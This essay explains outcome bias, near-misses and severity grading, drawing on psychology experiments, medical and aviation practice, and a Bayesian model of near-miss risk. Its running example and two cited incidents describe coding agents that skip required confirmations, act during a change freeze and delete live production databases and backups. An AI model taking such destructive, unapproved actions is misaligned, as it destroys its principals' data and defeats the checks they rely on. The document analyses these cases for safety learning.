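# Outcome Bias and Near-Misses: How a Harmless Result Changes the Judgment of Danger

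## Decisions, results, near-misses and severity grades

Outcome bias is the tendency to let a decision's result affect how one rates the decision, even when the result adds no relevant information about it. People with this bias think better of a surgeon's choice to operate when the patient lives, even if they know the odds were the same either way. Research on near-misses, events that could well have ended in harm but did not, has found that people often take them as a sign that things are safe. Both tendencies matter wherever people judge failures after the fact, including in courts, hospitals, aviation and, more recently, the reporting of AI failures.

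### The same failure twice

In an invented case, a small company lets a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software on its own, work on the servers behind its online shop. In March an engineer tells the agent to delete some old test data. The agent misreads the instruction, skips the confirmation that its standing instructions require, and deletes the live database containing every customer order. By chance, an employee had started a backup that morning, and it finished an hour before the deletion. The company restores the backup, and staff re-enter the missing hour of orders from confirmation emails. In June a new engineer who hasn't heard about the March deletion gives the agent the same instruction and permissions, and the agent makes the same mistake. This time the latest backup is three weeks old, so the company loses three weeks of orders.

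During a freeze on changes in July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit wiped a live database that included data on more than 1,200 executives (Fortune, 2025). OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes a case in which an agent deleted both the database and its backups, and the rental management platform PocketOS had a 30-hour outage.

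A severity grade is a label on a scale that runs from, say, minor to catastrophic. Whether the March and June deletions deserve the same grade depends on what the grade is for.

### What a grade is for

If the grade is used to settle compensation, the two deletions get different grades, because customers and owners can claim for what they lost, which was almost nothing in March and a great deal in June. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004), tort law in the United States, the law of civil wrongs, also treats a merely negligent person differently from one whose negligence leads to harm.

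It is harder to say whether results should affect blame. Philosophers use the term "moral luck" for cases, if there are any, in which people rightly judge someone for something that depended partly on chance. In a standard example, two conscientious drivers forget to have their brakes checked. Both drivers' brakes fail, but only one has a child in his path, and he hits the child. Most people accept that nobody should be judged for what is outside their control, yet most also blame the driver who hit the child more than the other. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart asked why a criminal should get a lighter punishment because the harm he intended happened not to occur. American law punishes attempted murder less severely than murder, though the Model Penal Code prescribes the same punishment for at least some attempts as for the completed crimes. Michael Zimmerman has defended a middle position,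 that someone whose act ends badly is responsible for more things but is not more blameworthy.

*Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988), the classic study of outcome bias, gives three practical reasons for letting the result count: a court seldom knows what the accused knew, the severity of the consequences is a clue to the degree of negligence, and a simple rule may set clearer precedents. So a person who grades the two engineers for blame can defend either answer. A person who grades the agent by its conduct, whatever damage followed, will give March and June the same mark, because in both cases it went beyond its instructions and skipped a check.

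The two deletions offer the same lessons for prevention. To prevent another, people need to know that the agent can misread this instruction, that it had permission to delete live data, and that backups depended on somebody remembering to make them. All of this was true in both March and June. Britain's Health and Safety Executive applies the same reasoning in its workbook *Investigating accidents and incidents* (2004). It says the difference between a near-miss and an accident is "often pure luck", and advises employers to set the level of an investigation by the potential consequences and the likelihood of recurrence, not simply by the injury on this occasion.

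Aviation has built this view into its rules. The International Civil Aviation Organization defines a serious incident as one with a high probability of an accident, and adds that the two differ "only in the result" (quoted in *30 years of investigating Serious Incidents*, 2024, by Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch, the AAIB). In the twenty years to mid-2023, the AAIB sent teams to 126 accidents and 279 incidents or serious incidents in commercial and emergency-service flying. It made safety recommendations after 65 of the accidents (52%) and 116 of the incidents (42%). The second figure shows that investigators can learn from events in which nobody was harmed, but it does not describe near-misses in general, because the AAIB picked those incidents for looking instructive or dangerous.

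Preventing accidents and assigning blame also interfere with each other. HSE compares two witnesses, one who says he turned the wrong valve because the valves all look alike, and another who says he has no idea how John was scalded. The candid answer is more likely after a near-miss, when nobody faces a lawsuit. This is one reason AAIB (2018) says that prevention is the sole objective of its investigations and that it is inappropriate to use its reports to assign fault.

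People also grade the severity of failures to decide where to direct their attention. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) adapts a four-level scale from an American military safety standard to the failures of AI agents. A failure at the top level halts automated processing at once, one at the next level goes to a human reviewer before anyone relies on the output, and one that leaves a usable result goes into periodic sampling. Grades used this way have to be assigned early, so the March deletion belonged at the top level from the moment it happened, before anyone had looked for a backup.

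### Decisions and their results

Behind each deletion stands a human decision: an engineer let the agent work on live data with permission to delete it. To rate that decision one has to ask what the engineer could have known and what was at stake. Suppose that the company's backup log, which both engineers had seen, put the chance of finding a fresh copy on any given day at one in ten. Write *p* for that chance. If the agent does delete the database, the expected loss is

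*p* × (loss with a fresh copy) + (1 − *p*) × (loss with an old copy).

The chance that the agent would make the mistake was the same both times, and so was every term in this sum. The results differed only by chance. The decision theorist Ward Edwards, whom Baron and Hershey quote, wrote that "a decision is therefore a bet", to be rated by its stakes and odds. If the June engineer had known what happened in March, her decision would have been worse than her colleague's because of that knowledge, not because of the result.

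A judge sometimes has good reason to consider the result. Baron and Hershey sort the information about a decision by who holds it. Actor information is what only the decision maker knew at the time, judge information is what only the later judge knows (usually the result), and joint information is what both know. When the decision maker knew something that the judge cannot find out, the result is a fair clue to it. A manager who has never opened the backup log, and hears only that three weeks of orders are gone, may reasonably suspect that someone was careless. The result is a more useful clue if the engineers have a motive to slant their account.

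People can also learn about future odds from a result if they don't already know those odds. Baron and Hershey illustrate this with a deck of cards. Someone who draws a red card from a deck of unknown make-up learns a little about its proportion of red cards. Someone who draws from an ordinary deck, puts the card back and reshuffles learns nothing, because they already knew the proportion. Similarly, a manager with no idea how often the company makes backups learns something from what happened in June, while a manager who trusts the log learns nothing about backups beyond what is already in it. What someone learns from the first card can help only with later draws and doesn't change how good the choice of that deck was.

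Outcome bias is the effect of a result on how someone judges a decision when none of these legitimate uses applies. The judge has all the relevant information the decision maker had, but still rates the decision differently depending on how it turned out. Baron and Hershey designed their experiments around that condition.

Hindsight bias, which Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated in 1975, is the separate error of thinking, once the result is known, that it was more predictable than it was. A manager shows hindsight bias if she says after June that everybody could see a disaster coming, when she would not have said so in May. The result has changed her estimate of the odds. Another manager shows outcome bias if he accepts that the chance of a fresh copy was one in ten on both days but still rates the June decision as worse than the March one. The result has changed his rating of the decision but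 not his estimate of the odds. Both errors can affect the same judgment. Someone who knows the bad result may overestimate how dangerous the decision was, which makes it look reckless, and then also mark it down for the result itself.

### Triggers, barriers and near-misses

A failure rarely leads to harm on its own. The Institute of Medicine's *Patient Safety* (2004) uses a model by the safety researcher Van der Schaaf in which an initial failure creates a dangerous situation, the official defenses prove inadequate, and an informal recovery may still catch the problem in time. The trigger is the failure or dangerous event that starts a possible path to harm, in this case the agent's command to delete. A barrier is anything meant to stop a trigger from leading to harm, such as a backup, a filter or a required check. Of the company's two barriers, the confirmation rule failed in both months,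 and the backup worked in March but failed in June. Retyping orders from old emails was the informal recovery, since nobody had planned for staff to do it.

A near-miss is an event that had a real chance of ending in harm but didn't, at least partly by luck. The National Academy of Engineering's *A Note on Definitions* (2004) describes it as a series of events that needed just one more to become an accident. In March, that event would have been an employee forgetting about the backup. But the company did temporarily lose an hour of orders, which a strict reader could call an incident with slight harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists where to draw the line between a realized incident and a near-miss as an unsettled question for AI.

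Other writers use "near-miss" more loosely. Suppose that in March an engineer had seen the command and cut the agent's connection in time, or that the server had refused the command because the agent's account lacked permission. The Institute of Medicine would call either case a near-miss, since its definition covers harm that did not occur because of "chance, prevention, or mitigation". The US Department of Veterans Affairs' National Center for Patient Safety also counts both chance and timely intervention. PSNet's primer for clinicians, *Adverse Events, Near Misses, and Errors* (2019), uses the word both ways. It defines a near-miss as an event in which the patient escaped harm "only because of chance", but then also includes events that were caught early. Its example is a patient who is given his roommate's pills, notices that they are not his and alerts the nurse. Woodier, Burnett and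 Sampson asked people from several industries and found no clear agreement on what a near-miss is (*Updating Eindhoven*, 2024).

The loose use hides differences in how reliably harm would be prevented next time, which matter for judging danger. A server that refuses the command will very probably refuse it again, but the watchful engineer may be away, and an employee's whim to make a backup can't be relied on. Investigators at Hong Kong's air accident authority, the AAIA, ask whether there was a credible way for the incident to become an accident, and then look at the defenses that remained, leaving out those that had already failed. If several would have had to fail together for an accident to happen, they consider the defenses effective and classify the event as an ordinary incident. If few or none remained, or only "providence" prevented the accident, they classify it as a serious incident.

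By that test, the March incident was serious. But if the company had made automatic backups every hour, the restored copy would have been a barrier that worked as designed. A one-line record, "database deleted, restored from backup", would fit both cases, so a grader would have to ask why the backup existed.

### Actual and potential severity

Actual severity measures the harm that occurred, and potential severity measures the harm that the same failure could have caused. The March failure was minor in actual severity and the June failure was major. Their potential severity is equal, and at least major, because the March failure could also have caused the harm that occurred in June.

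The gap between the two grades can be wide. In July 2017 a Boeing 737 took off from Belfast with its engines at 60% of their maximum rated thrust, after someone entered an outside temperature of −52°C instead of 16°C into the flight computer. The plane hit a runway light 36 centimeters tall, 29 meters past the end of the runway, and flew on undamaged to Corfu. According to the AAIB, it climbed away without hitting anything else only because the ground beyond the runway was flat and open, and an engine failure at the wrong moment could have been catastrophic.

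Hospital grading systems differ on whether an incident's severity should reflect the harm it caused or the harm it could have caused. *How to Use a Safety Assessment Code Matrix*, from the Betsy Lehman Center, Massachusetts's patient safety agency, gives the example of a patient who slides off a shower chair and hits his face, hip and shoulder. X-rays show no fracture, so the actual severity is minor, but similar falls have killed people, so the potential severity is catastrophic. The evaluator uses the higher of the two. Combined with a probability of "occasional", this puts the fall in the top risk class, and it gets a full investigation. In New Zealand, the Health Quality & Safety Commission's *Hospital and specialist services Severity Assessment Code (SAC) examples 2023* (2023) bases the final rating on the harm the patient experienced, and explicitly not on the number or type of lessons.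 Near-misses go in the lowest of its four classes. Grades from the two systems are therefore not directly comparable, despite their similar names.

Grading by potential severity needs a limit, because with enough imagination almost any slip could end in catastrophe. Graders usually consider only a "reasonable" worst case or a credible scenario. Choosing one takes judgment, as does rating its probability, which the Massachusetts agency itself calls the most subjective part of the exercise. Rules that mix actual and potential severity can also produce inconsistent grades. The basic instruction in the Betsy Lehman Center's *Safety assessment code matrix* is to grade actual harm by the patient's true condition and close calls by the worst case. Taken literally, this would make the March deletion minor because an hour of orders was lost, but major if the backup had finished a minute before the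 deletion and nothing had been lost. Taking the higher grade, as in the shower example, removes the inconsistency.

### Warning or false alarm

The risk communication consultant Peter Sandman has asked whether a near-miss is a warning or a false alarm. Sandman (2014) argued that the answer depends on what one already knows. If experience has shown that the ratio of near-misses to accidents is low, more near-misses mean more accidents to come. If the ratio is unknown, each near-miss is some evidence that the behavior rarely causes harm, and it is rational to be slightly reassured.

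The other question is when people read too much into a harmless result. Robin Dillon-Merrill, Catherine Tinsley and Matthew Cronin, whose work Sandman discusses, distinguish two ways of interpreting the same event. In a resilient reading, a near-miss is a disaster that did not happen, and so a sign that the system can cope. In a vulnerable reading, it is a disaster that "almost happened", as a PreventionWeb article puts it, and so a sign that the system is exposed. The March engineer could truthfully say that the shop was back within the day, or that it survived because a colleague had a spare moment that morning. He might also still put the chance of a fresh backup at one in ten, but feel easier about letting the agent run. How dangerous a situation feels is called perceived risk, and it is distinct from the probability of harm that a person would state or calculate.

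## How a known result changes the rating of a decision

### Fixing the odds in advance

To demonstrate outcome bias, an experimenter must rule out legitimate reasons for considering the result, and early experiments did not. In 1966 the psychologist Elaine Walster found that people held a driver more "responsible" for an accident when the damage was worse. But someone who calls a driver responsible may mean that he deserves punishment, and there are respectable reasons to punish worse consequences more severely. In 1981 Mitchell and Kalb gave nurses descriptions of poor nursing, such as leaving a bed rail down. The nurses judged their colleague more responsible if the patient fell out of bed, and they also thought the fall had been more likely. Baron and Hershey point out that this inference may have been sensible, because a patient who fell was perhaps not alert or was sleeping fitfully,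 and the nurse on duty could have seen that.

The difficulty is actor information, which here means what only the nurse on duty knew. Baron and Hershey removed this difficulty by telling participants the probability of every result as the decision maker had known it. Stating the odds also guards against hindsight bias, because someone who has just read that 8% of patients die can less easily conclude afterwards that death was always likely. They also asked about "the quality of thinking" behind the decision, which is harder to confuse with blame. Any remaining difference between the ratings after a good and a bad result would then be a direct effect of the result.

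### Operations, gambles and cards

In Experiment 1, twenty students at the University of Pennsylvania rated 15 medical decisions on a seven-point scale, from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite decision would be inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). One case concerned a 55-year-old man whose chest pain had forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decided to go ahead. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. In the scale's wording, the rating fell from roughly "correct, but the opposite would be reasonable too" to roughly a toss-up.

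Every student rated both versions, with other cases in between. Across the seven matched pairs in the questionnaire, decisions scored 0.70 points higher on average after a success. Students rated the successful version higher in 44% of comparisons and lower in 9%. In the other 46% they gave the same rating twice, and many said they had remembered their earlier answer and repeated it. The result had no effect in one pair, where a physician who ordered a worthless test before treating a foot infection was rated 1.15 if the treatment worked and 1.20 if it didn't.

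A reader of a medical story may suspect that the doctor knew more than the story mentions. Experiment 3 therefore used gambles on a fair roulette wheel, where the gambler could have no extra knowledge. Forty students rated the decisions on a scale from −30 to 30. In one case, a man chose between $200 for certain and an 80% chance of $300. When he took the gamble, the students rated his decision 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. Across all the gambles of this kind, decisions were rated 9.9 points higher after a win than after a loss.

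The students' ratings also depended on what would have happened if the man had chosen differently. When he took the certain $200 and then learned that the gamble would have lost, the students rated his decision 15.1. When he learned that it would have won, they rated it 9.3, although he had made the same choice and had the same $200. Such forgone results changed ratings by an average of 5.0 points, about half the effect of the results people experienced.

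In Experiment 5, the decision maker who lost was the better one. Baron and Hershey asked 111 students in Baron's own course to imagine a partner who would pick card decks for both of them. A red card would win each of them $20 and a black card nothing. The ordinary deck had 26 red cards and 26 black, and the make-up of the "mystery deck" was unknown. In two of the four versions, the partner chose the mystery deck first, then switched to the ordinary deck after the card was put back. Some students read that both draws had won and others that both had lost.

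A red card from the mystery deck is a reason to stay with that deck. If every mix of colors was equally likely at the start, one red card raises the chance of red on the next draw from 1/2 to about 2/3, and one black card lowers it to about 1/3. So switching worsened the odds for the partner who had won and improved them for the partner who had lost. Before and after reading about the draws, the students stated how much they would pay, or would want to be paid, to let the partner make two more choices for them. Of the 29 who read about the winning partner, 13 became more willing to let the partner choose and one became less willing. Of the 29 who read about the losing partner, three became more willing and 12 less.

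### People who reject the result and use it anyway

Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students in Experiment 1 whether they should have taken the results into account. Seven said no and one was unsure, but the seven had still rated successful decisions higher. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the results, and all four had rated successful decisions higher, by 0.29 to 1.43 points.

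Experiment 4 tested this effect more strictly. The 29 students read about physicians who decided on operations but never performed them, so a death could not be blamed on their surgical skill. Baron and Hershey counted ratings only from students who had said that the result was irrelevant to their ratings. The result still had a small effect, of 2.9 points on the 60-point scale for the decision and 3.4 points on a 100-point scale for the physician's future competence as a decision maker.

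The original participants were small groups of students at one university. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the bypass case with 692 people recruited online, each of whom read only one version. They rated the physician's decision 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure. When the patient himself had decided, the ratings were 1.76 and 0.90. Psychologists often express such gaps as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread. Here *d* was 1.10 for the physician and 0.77 for the patient, compared with 0.53 and 0.21 in the original experiment.

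The effect may have grown partly because of the replication's design. Participants could not repeat an earlier answer from memory. They also had to answer correctly whether the operation had succeeded before they could rate the decision, which drew their attention to the result. Aiyer and colleagues acknowledge this. They also tested only one medical story.

Their participants also disagreed with Baron's students about whether results ought to count. On a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely yes"), the four groups averaged between 4.1 and 4.5. Only 44 people answered 1 or 2, and they still rated the decision 1.71 after a success and 0.96 after a failure (*d* = 0.64, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 0.21 to 1.08 because the group was so small). These 44 made a mistake by their own standard. Most of the others were prepared to defend letting the result count, at least after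 they had done so, since the question about principle came after the rating. Calling their ratings biased means accepting decision theorists' view of what makes a decision good over theirs.

### Does success raise the rating or failure lower it?

An experiment that compares only good and bad results cannot show which of the two changed people's ratings. In *Refinement of Outcome Bias Measurement in the Parental Decision-Making Context*, Damnjanović, Ilić and colleagues (2019) therefore added a version with no result. They asked 46 parents to rate other parents' decisions to go against an authority's advice about a child, for example on vaccination. They expected bad results to shift the ratings more than good ones, but in some of the situations good results shifted them more.

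The effect of a good result is the one relevant to near-misses. Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024) ran a larger study with the same kind of baseline, *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome*. They sent case descriptions to 191 Dutch physicians, most of them in emergency medicine, and randomly varied whether each case ended well, ended badly or had no stated ending. The four cases came from an earlier American study and ranged from excellent care to poor. The table gives the share of physicians who called the care adequate in three of these cases.

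| Case | Care as designed | Bad result | No result | Good result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain | Good | 44% | 84% | 88% |
| Trauma | Below average | 9% | 31% | 43% |
| Chest pain | Poor | 5% | 8% | 24% |

A bad result nearly halved the share of physicians who approved of good care, while a good result made little difference. Few physicians approved of poor care, but a good result tripled the share, from 8% to 24%, which was a larger change than a bad result made. A harmless result thus seems able to make poor care look acceptable, though the confidence intervals for the two figures overlap slightly, so this increase needs to be replicated. In the fourth case, a headache with excellent care, the result made no difference.

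Plaum and colleagues asked the physicians to estimate the odds rather than giving them the odds, so the study also measured hindsight bias. In the abdominal pain case, physicians who were not told the outcome put the chance of a bad result at 15%, while those told of a bad outcome put it at 32%. In the chest pain case, physicians told of a good outcome put it at 38%, compared with 49% among those not told the outcome. These differences in estimates probably caused some of the difference in ratings.

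### Reviewers, teachers and coaches

A known result can also change how professional reviewers, not just students, rate care. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, tested this with 112 practicing anesthesiologists. They took 21 cases in which a patient had come to harm under anesthesia and wrote a second version of each, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. When they made a temporary injury permanent, the share of reviewers who rated the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points. When they made a permanent injury temporary, it rose by 28 points. The effect was statistically significant in 15 of the 21 pairs.

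Cheney later described this work at a meeting on anesthesia safety, which Cooper summarized in *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies*. Each reviewer had seen only one version of a case, so nobody could notice the switch. In a related study, Cheney's group had pairs of reviewers read the same malpractice file independently. They agreed only slightly about the care when the injury was temporary and more when it was permanent, but the higher agreement could have come from a shared tendency to condemn care after a permanent injury. Agreement between reviewers who know the result is therefore weak evidence that they have judged the care correctly.

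*Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation* (van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues, 2025) reports a more recent experiment on teaching, in which 62 Dutch supervisors read six stories about trainee doctors. In each story, the trainee settled on one diagnosis and failed to consider or test for another. One trainee, for example, treated a breathless patient for pneumonia without checking for a blood clot in the lung. The patient recovered in half of the stories each supervisor read, and in the other half got worse because the trainee had missed the true diagnosis.

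The supervisors scored the trainees from 1 to 10, and in the Netherlands 6 is a pass. The same oversight earned an average of 6.26, a pass, when the patient recovered and 5.25, a fail, when the patient came to harm. About 97% of the points in the supervisors' written comments were about the trainee's reasoning rather than the patient's outcome, so a trainee reading them would find little sign that the outcome had affected the score. When the supervisors scored the trainees again after writing their comments, the scores did not change significantly.

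These physicians had no stated odds. A reviewer could take a permanent injury as a sign of a lapse that the file omits, and with a real file he might be right. A supervisor could assume that a trainee whose patient recovered had sensed the right diagnosis. The medical studies show that results strongly influence experienced people's judgments in realistic conditions, but they don't isolate the direct effect as cleanly as the roulette wheel does.

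Football offers a way to isolate luck outside the laboratory. In *Fooled by Performance Randomness*, Gauriot and Page (2019) studied shots that hit the frame of the goal, where a few centimeters decide whether the ball goes in. By their account in The Conversation's *Skill vs luck*, 2,387 of these shots went in and 10,679 bounced away. They compared each goal with misses taken from within 45 centimeters of the same spot on the field and found no visible difference in the players' skill or performance.

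Journalists nevertheless gave much higher match ratings to the players who scored, and coaches gave those players more playing time in the next match. According to UTS (2019), Page's university, the lucky goal helped most when it was critical to the outcome of the match and when the player was not yet established. The journalists' ratings are partly defensible, because a match rating may be meant to record what a player contributed, and a lucky goal is still a contribution. But a coach picking the next team has to predict how people will play, and Gauriot and Page found that better expected performance did not explain the extra playing time.

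Basketball coaches seem to make a similar mistake about their own decisions. Lefgren, Platt and Price, whom Aiyer and colleagues cite, found that coaches were more likely to change their strategy after a loss even when the loss was narrow and uninformative.

### Explanations

Baron and Hershey offer three explanations for the bias. One is that people may overuse a normally helpful rule, that bad results come from bad decisions. People could learn this rule from seeing others punished for reasonable choices that went wrong. Some participants in Experiment 4 and a pilot for it stated the rule outright, although the cases were designed so that it would not apply. The explanation fits all five experiments, but it is hard to test because it predicts little beyond the bias itself.

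A known result may draw attention to some arguments at the expense of others. When a patient dies on the operating table, the risk of death stands out as a reason against operating, and it may still stand out when someone judging the decision tries to think back to the time it was made. Experiment 2 tested this explanation by having 41 students rate decisions and then rate the importance of various considerations, such as the chance that the operation would cause death. If the explanation is right, students should give more weight to the points in favor of a decision after it has turned out well.

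People's attention shifted with the result when they judged physicians' decisions to operate, but not when they judged patients' decisions to operate or decisions about a cancer test, although the result affected the ratings of all three. In the roulette experiment, attention shifted with the results people experienced but not reliably with the results of options they didn't choose. Baron and Hershey conclude that attention can explain only part of the bias, and say they cannot account for the uneven pattern.

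Their third explanation is that people treat luck as a personal trait. One participant wrote that a good result "shows that the physician has good luck with his decisions." Anyone who believes this has a reason to hand the next decision to the lucky card player. The experiments did not test the belief directly, and a few comments are too little evidence to tell how common it is. A related error is to mistake luck for merit. *Chance Neglect in Performance Judgments* (Hong and Henrich, 2026) reports experiments in which people attributed success and failure too strongly to skill or effort and underestimated chance.

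Aiyer and colleagues also used the replication to test other possible explanations for the effect. How responsible participants held the decision maker did not help to explain the ratings, and they assigned more responsibility after a success (6.0 on a seven-point scale) than after a failure (5.5). Participants who read about a success were also more inclined to say that most people would have chosen the operation, which accounted for roughly 15% of the effect. The researchers had not planned that last analysis in advance and describe its result as very early.

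### When a result deserves weight

The main objection to this research is that judges outside the laboratory seldom know everything the decision maker knew, so the result is often a fair clue. An invented example shows how much weight it should get. Suppose that one engineer in five is careless, that careless engineers lose data in 20% of risky jobs, and that careful ones lose data in 5%. A manager who knows nothing else about an engineer should put the chance that he is careless at 20%. If he then loses data, the chance becomes

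(0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.5.

If the job ends without a loss, the same calculation gives about 17%. So the manager is right to think much worse of the engineer after a loss, but a harmless result should hardly improve her opinion of him. If she already knows from the records that he was careful, neither result should change her view of how he worked.

Economists apply the same reasoning to pay. Under Bengt Holmström's informativeness principle, which The Conversation summarizes, an employer should reward an imperfect sign of performance only to the extent that it is likely to reflect performance. A goal is usually evidence of how well a striker played, but a shot that goes in off the post is almost no better evidence than one from the same place that hits the post and misses. The extra playing time is therefore a reward for luck.

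This defense justifies part of what the anesthesiologists and the supervisors did, but it applies less well to the experiments that fixed the odds. Baron and Hershey concede that participants may not have believed they had all the facts. But if disbelief produced the effect, it should have been weaker for a roulette wheel than for an operation. Instead, the result moved ratings more for the gambles (9.9 points on a 60-point scale) than for physicians' decisions to operate (5.0 points on the same scale), though the comparison is rough because the students and the stakes were different. The defense fits the card experiment even less well, because a student who used the draws properly would have preferred the partner who lost.

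A different defense is that results are proper grounds for blame, whatever they reveal about the decision. This is the question of moral luck, and philosophers usually assume that ordinary people blame the unlucky more. Kneer and Machery, in *No luck for moral luck* (2019), tested that assumption with a story about two mothers. Each leaves her two-year-old son beside a filling bath for five minutes while she answers the phone, believing that he will wait. When they return, Beth's son is standing where she left him, but Anna's has drowned.

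When Kneer and Machery showed 95 people both stories, 89% rated the two mothers' actions as equally wrong and 87% rated the mothers as equally blameworthy, but only 64% gave them equal punishment. In another group, asked directly whether the two deserved the same treatment, 87% agreed that they were equally to blame and 52% that they deserved equal punishment. Among people who saw only one story, however, those who saw Anna's rated her action as more wrong than the others rated Beth's (*d* = 0.44). They also thought her more blameworthy (*d* = 0.39) and wanted to punish her much more (*d* = 0.79).

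Many people still want to punish the unlucky mother more after comparing the two cases. That looks like a considered view, so outcome bias is a poor name for it. But the differences in wrongness and blame mostly disappear once people see the cases together, which suggests that they would not defend those differences if someone pointed them out. A survey can't settle whether people ought to blame the unlucky more, but it undercuts the claim that nearly everyone does so on reflection. As Kneer and Machery note, everyday judgment is like reading only one of the stories, because people rarely have the other ending to compare.

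They then had 566 people each read one story and asked them what the mother had known and how dangerous the situation had been. Readers of the two versions gave the same answers about what she knew and believed. But those who read about the drowning put the chance of an accident at 59%, compared with 47% for those who read about the harmless ending, and they agreed more strongly that the mother should have seen the danger. Statistical analysis suggested that the death led to harsher judgments largely by making the accident seem more probable and the mother therefore more negligent. The death may also have had some direct effect on judgments of wrongness and punishment.

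Unlike the bypass story, the bath story gives no odds, so a reader has to guess how often a toddler left alone will climb in, and may fairly treat a drowning as evidence. Kneer and Machery accept that this could be rational up to a point, but reply that the law and most ethical theories define negligence by the probability of harm at the time of the act, which the result cannot change. A harmless ending may fairly lower a judge's estimate of the danger, by an amount that depends on what the judge already knew, but it does not change what Beth should have foreseen when she left the room.

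## What a near-miss shows about risk

Judging whether relief after a near-miss is biased requires first working out how much relief the event justifies. Elementary probability gives a standard. It involves splitting the risk into two parts, because a near-miss should raise the estimate of one and often lower the estimate of the other.

### Two unknowns

Call each job that the coding agent does on the company's live servers a run. For a run to end in harm, a trigger has to occur and every barrier has to fail. Write *a* for the chance of a trigger on one run and *q* for the chance that a trigger leads to harm. The risk per run is

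*a* × *q*.

If *a* is 0.01 and *q* is 0.5, the agent issues a mistaken command about once in 100 runs and half of those commands do damage. The risk is then 0.005, or one run in 200.

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, use the same form but add the average size of the loss as a third factor. In their version, the chance that a failure causes harm depends on how much the system does without a person checking it. They argue that existing AI risk frameworks concentrate on making failures rarer and largely neglect this second factor.

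A near-miss shows that triggers happen, which raises the estimate of *a*, and that a trigger can pass without harm, which lowers the estimate of *q*. Whether the product of the two estimates rises or falls depends on how much each one changes, which depends on what people knew beforehand.

### A worked example

Suppose the company starts with rough guesses about *a* and *q*. Statisticians often describe such guesses with a beta distribution, whose two numbers work like counts of earlier events and non-events. Beta(1,99) for *a* has an average of 1/(1 + 99), or 0.01, and is roughly equivalent to having seen one trigger in 100 earlier runs. Under Beta(1,1) for *q*, every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely, so the average is 0.5. If the two guesses are independent, the starting risk is the product of the averages, 0.005.

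New evidence adds to the counts. After 100 runs with one harmless trigger, the guess for *a* becomes Beta(2,198), with an average of 0.01, and the guess for *q* becomes Beta(1,2), with an average of one third. The risk is now about 0.0033. The table gives the same calculation for other records.

| Record | Estimate of *a* | Estimate of *q* | Risk per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any runs | 0.010 | 0.50 | 0.0050 |
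| 100 runs, no trigger | 0.005 | 0.50 | 0.0025 |
| 100 runs, one harmless trigger | 0.010 | 0.33 | 0.0033 |
| 100 runs, one harmful trigger | 0.010 | 0.67 | 0.0067 |
| 100 runs, 20 harmless triggers | 0.105 | 0.045 | 0.0048 |

Whether the agent seems safer or more dangerous after the near-miss depends on the comparison. The estimate is a third lower than it was before the 100 runs, but a third higher than it would have been if those runs had passed without a trigger. A manager could truthfully quote the first comparison to reassure the board, or the second to ask for money for better backups.

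The second comparison isolates the near-miss, because the fall since the start comes mainly from the 99 quiet runs. If the manager hears the news in two parts, she first learns that a trigger occurred on one of the 100 runs, and her estimate rises from 0.0025 to 0.005. Then she learns that it did no harm, and her estimate falls to 0.0033. The harmless ending is a reason for relief, but it only partly offsets the news that the agent tried to delete a live database.

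After 20 harmless triggers, the estimated risk is nearly twice what it is after none. The first near-miss adds about 0.0008 to the estimate and the next 19 together add only about 0.0014, because each one is also further evidence that triggers seldom do damage. One harmful trigger still gives a higher estimate than 20 harmless ones. So a person who starts out knowing little about *q* should think the agent more dangerous after a loss than after a near-miss, and that difference is not outcome bias.

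### When people already know one of the odds

Now suppose the company knows that *q* is 0.5, perhaps from long experience with similar systems. One harmless trigger in 100 runs then gives a risk of 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, twice the figure for no trigger. One harmful trigger gives the same 0.005, because *q* is already known and the estimate depends only on whether the trigger occurred.

The March engineer was in nearly this position. He already knew the odds of a fresh backup from the log, so the deletion was the only new information. It should have made him less comfortable letting the agent run, so if he felt more comfortable afterwards, he was mistaken.

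The reverse can also happen. Suppose the company has long experience of how often the agent makes mistakes, so that its guess for *a* is Beta(10,990), but it still knows nothing about *q*. The average of *a* is 0.01 as before, but one more trigger hardly changes it. After 100 quiet runs the risk is about 0.0045, and after 100 runs with one harmless trigger it is 0.0033. Here a near-miss is better news than a quiet period because it is the first test of *q*.

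Let *s* be the first number in the guess for *a*, and *m* the sum of the two numbers in the guess for *q*. Compared with a quiet run, a harmless trigger multiplies the estimate of *a* by (*s* + 1)/*s* and the estimate of *q* by *m*/(*m* + 1). The estimated risk is the product of the two estimates, so it rises whenever *m* is larger than *s*, or roughly when people know more about what happens after a trigger than about how often triggers occur. In the main example *m* is 2 and *s* is 1, so the near-miss raises the estimated risk. In the last example *m* is 2 and *s* is 10, so the near-miss lowers it.

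The rule refines Sandman's answer to whether a near-miss is a warning or a false alarm. For a near-miss to be reassuring, the company must know fairly well how often triggers occur, as well as not knowing the ratio of near-misses to accidents. Not knowing the ratio isn't enough by itself, since in the main example the company knew nothing about *q* and the risk still rose.

### A barrier that worked and a lucky escape

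So far the company has known only that a trigger did no harm. Knowing why can reverse the conclusion about *q*.

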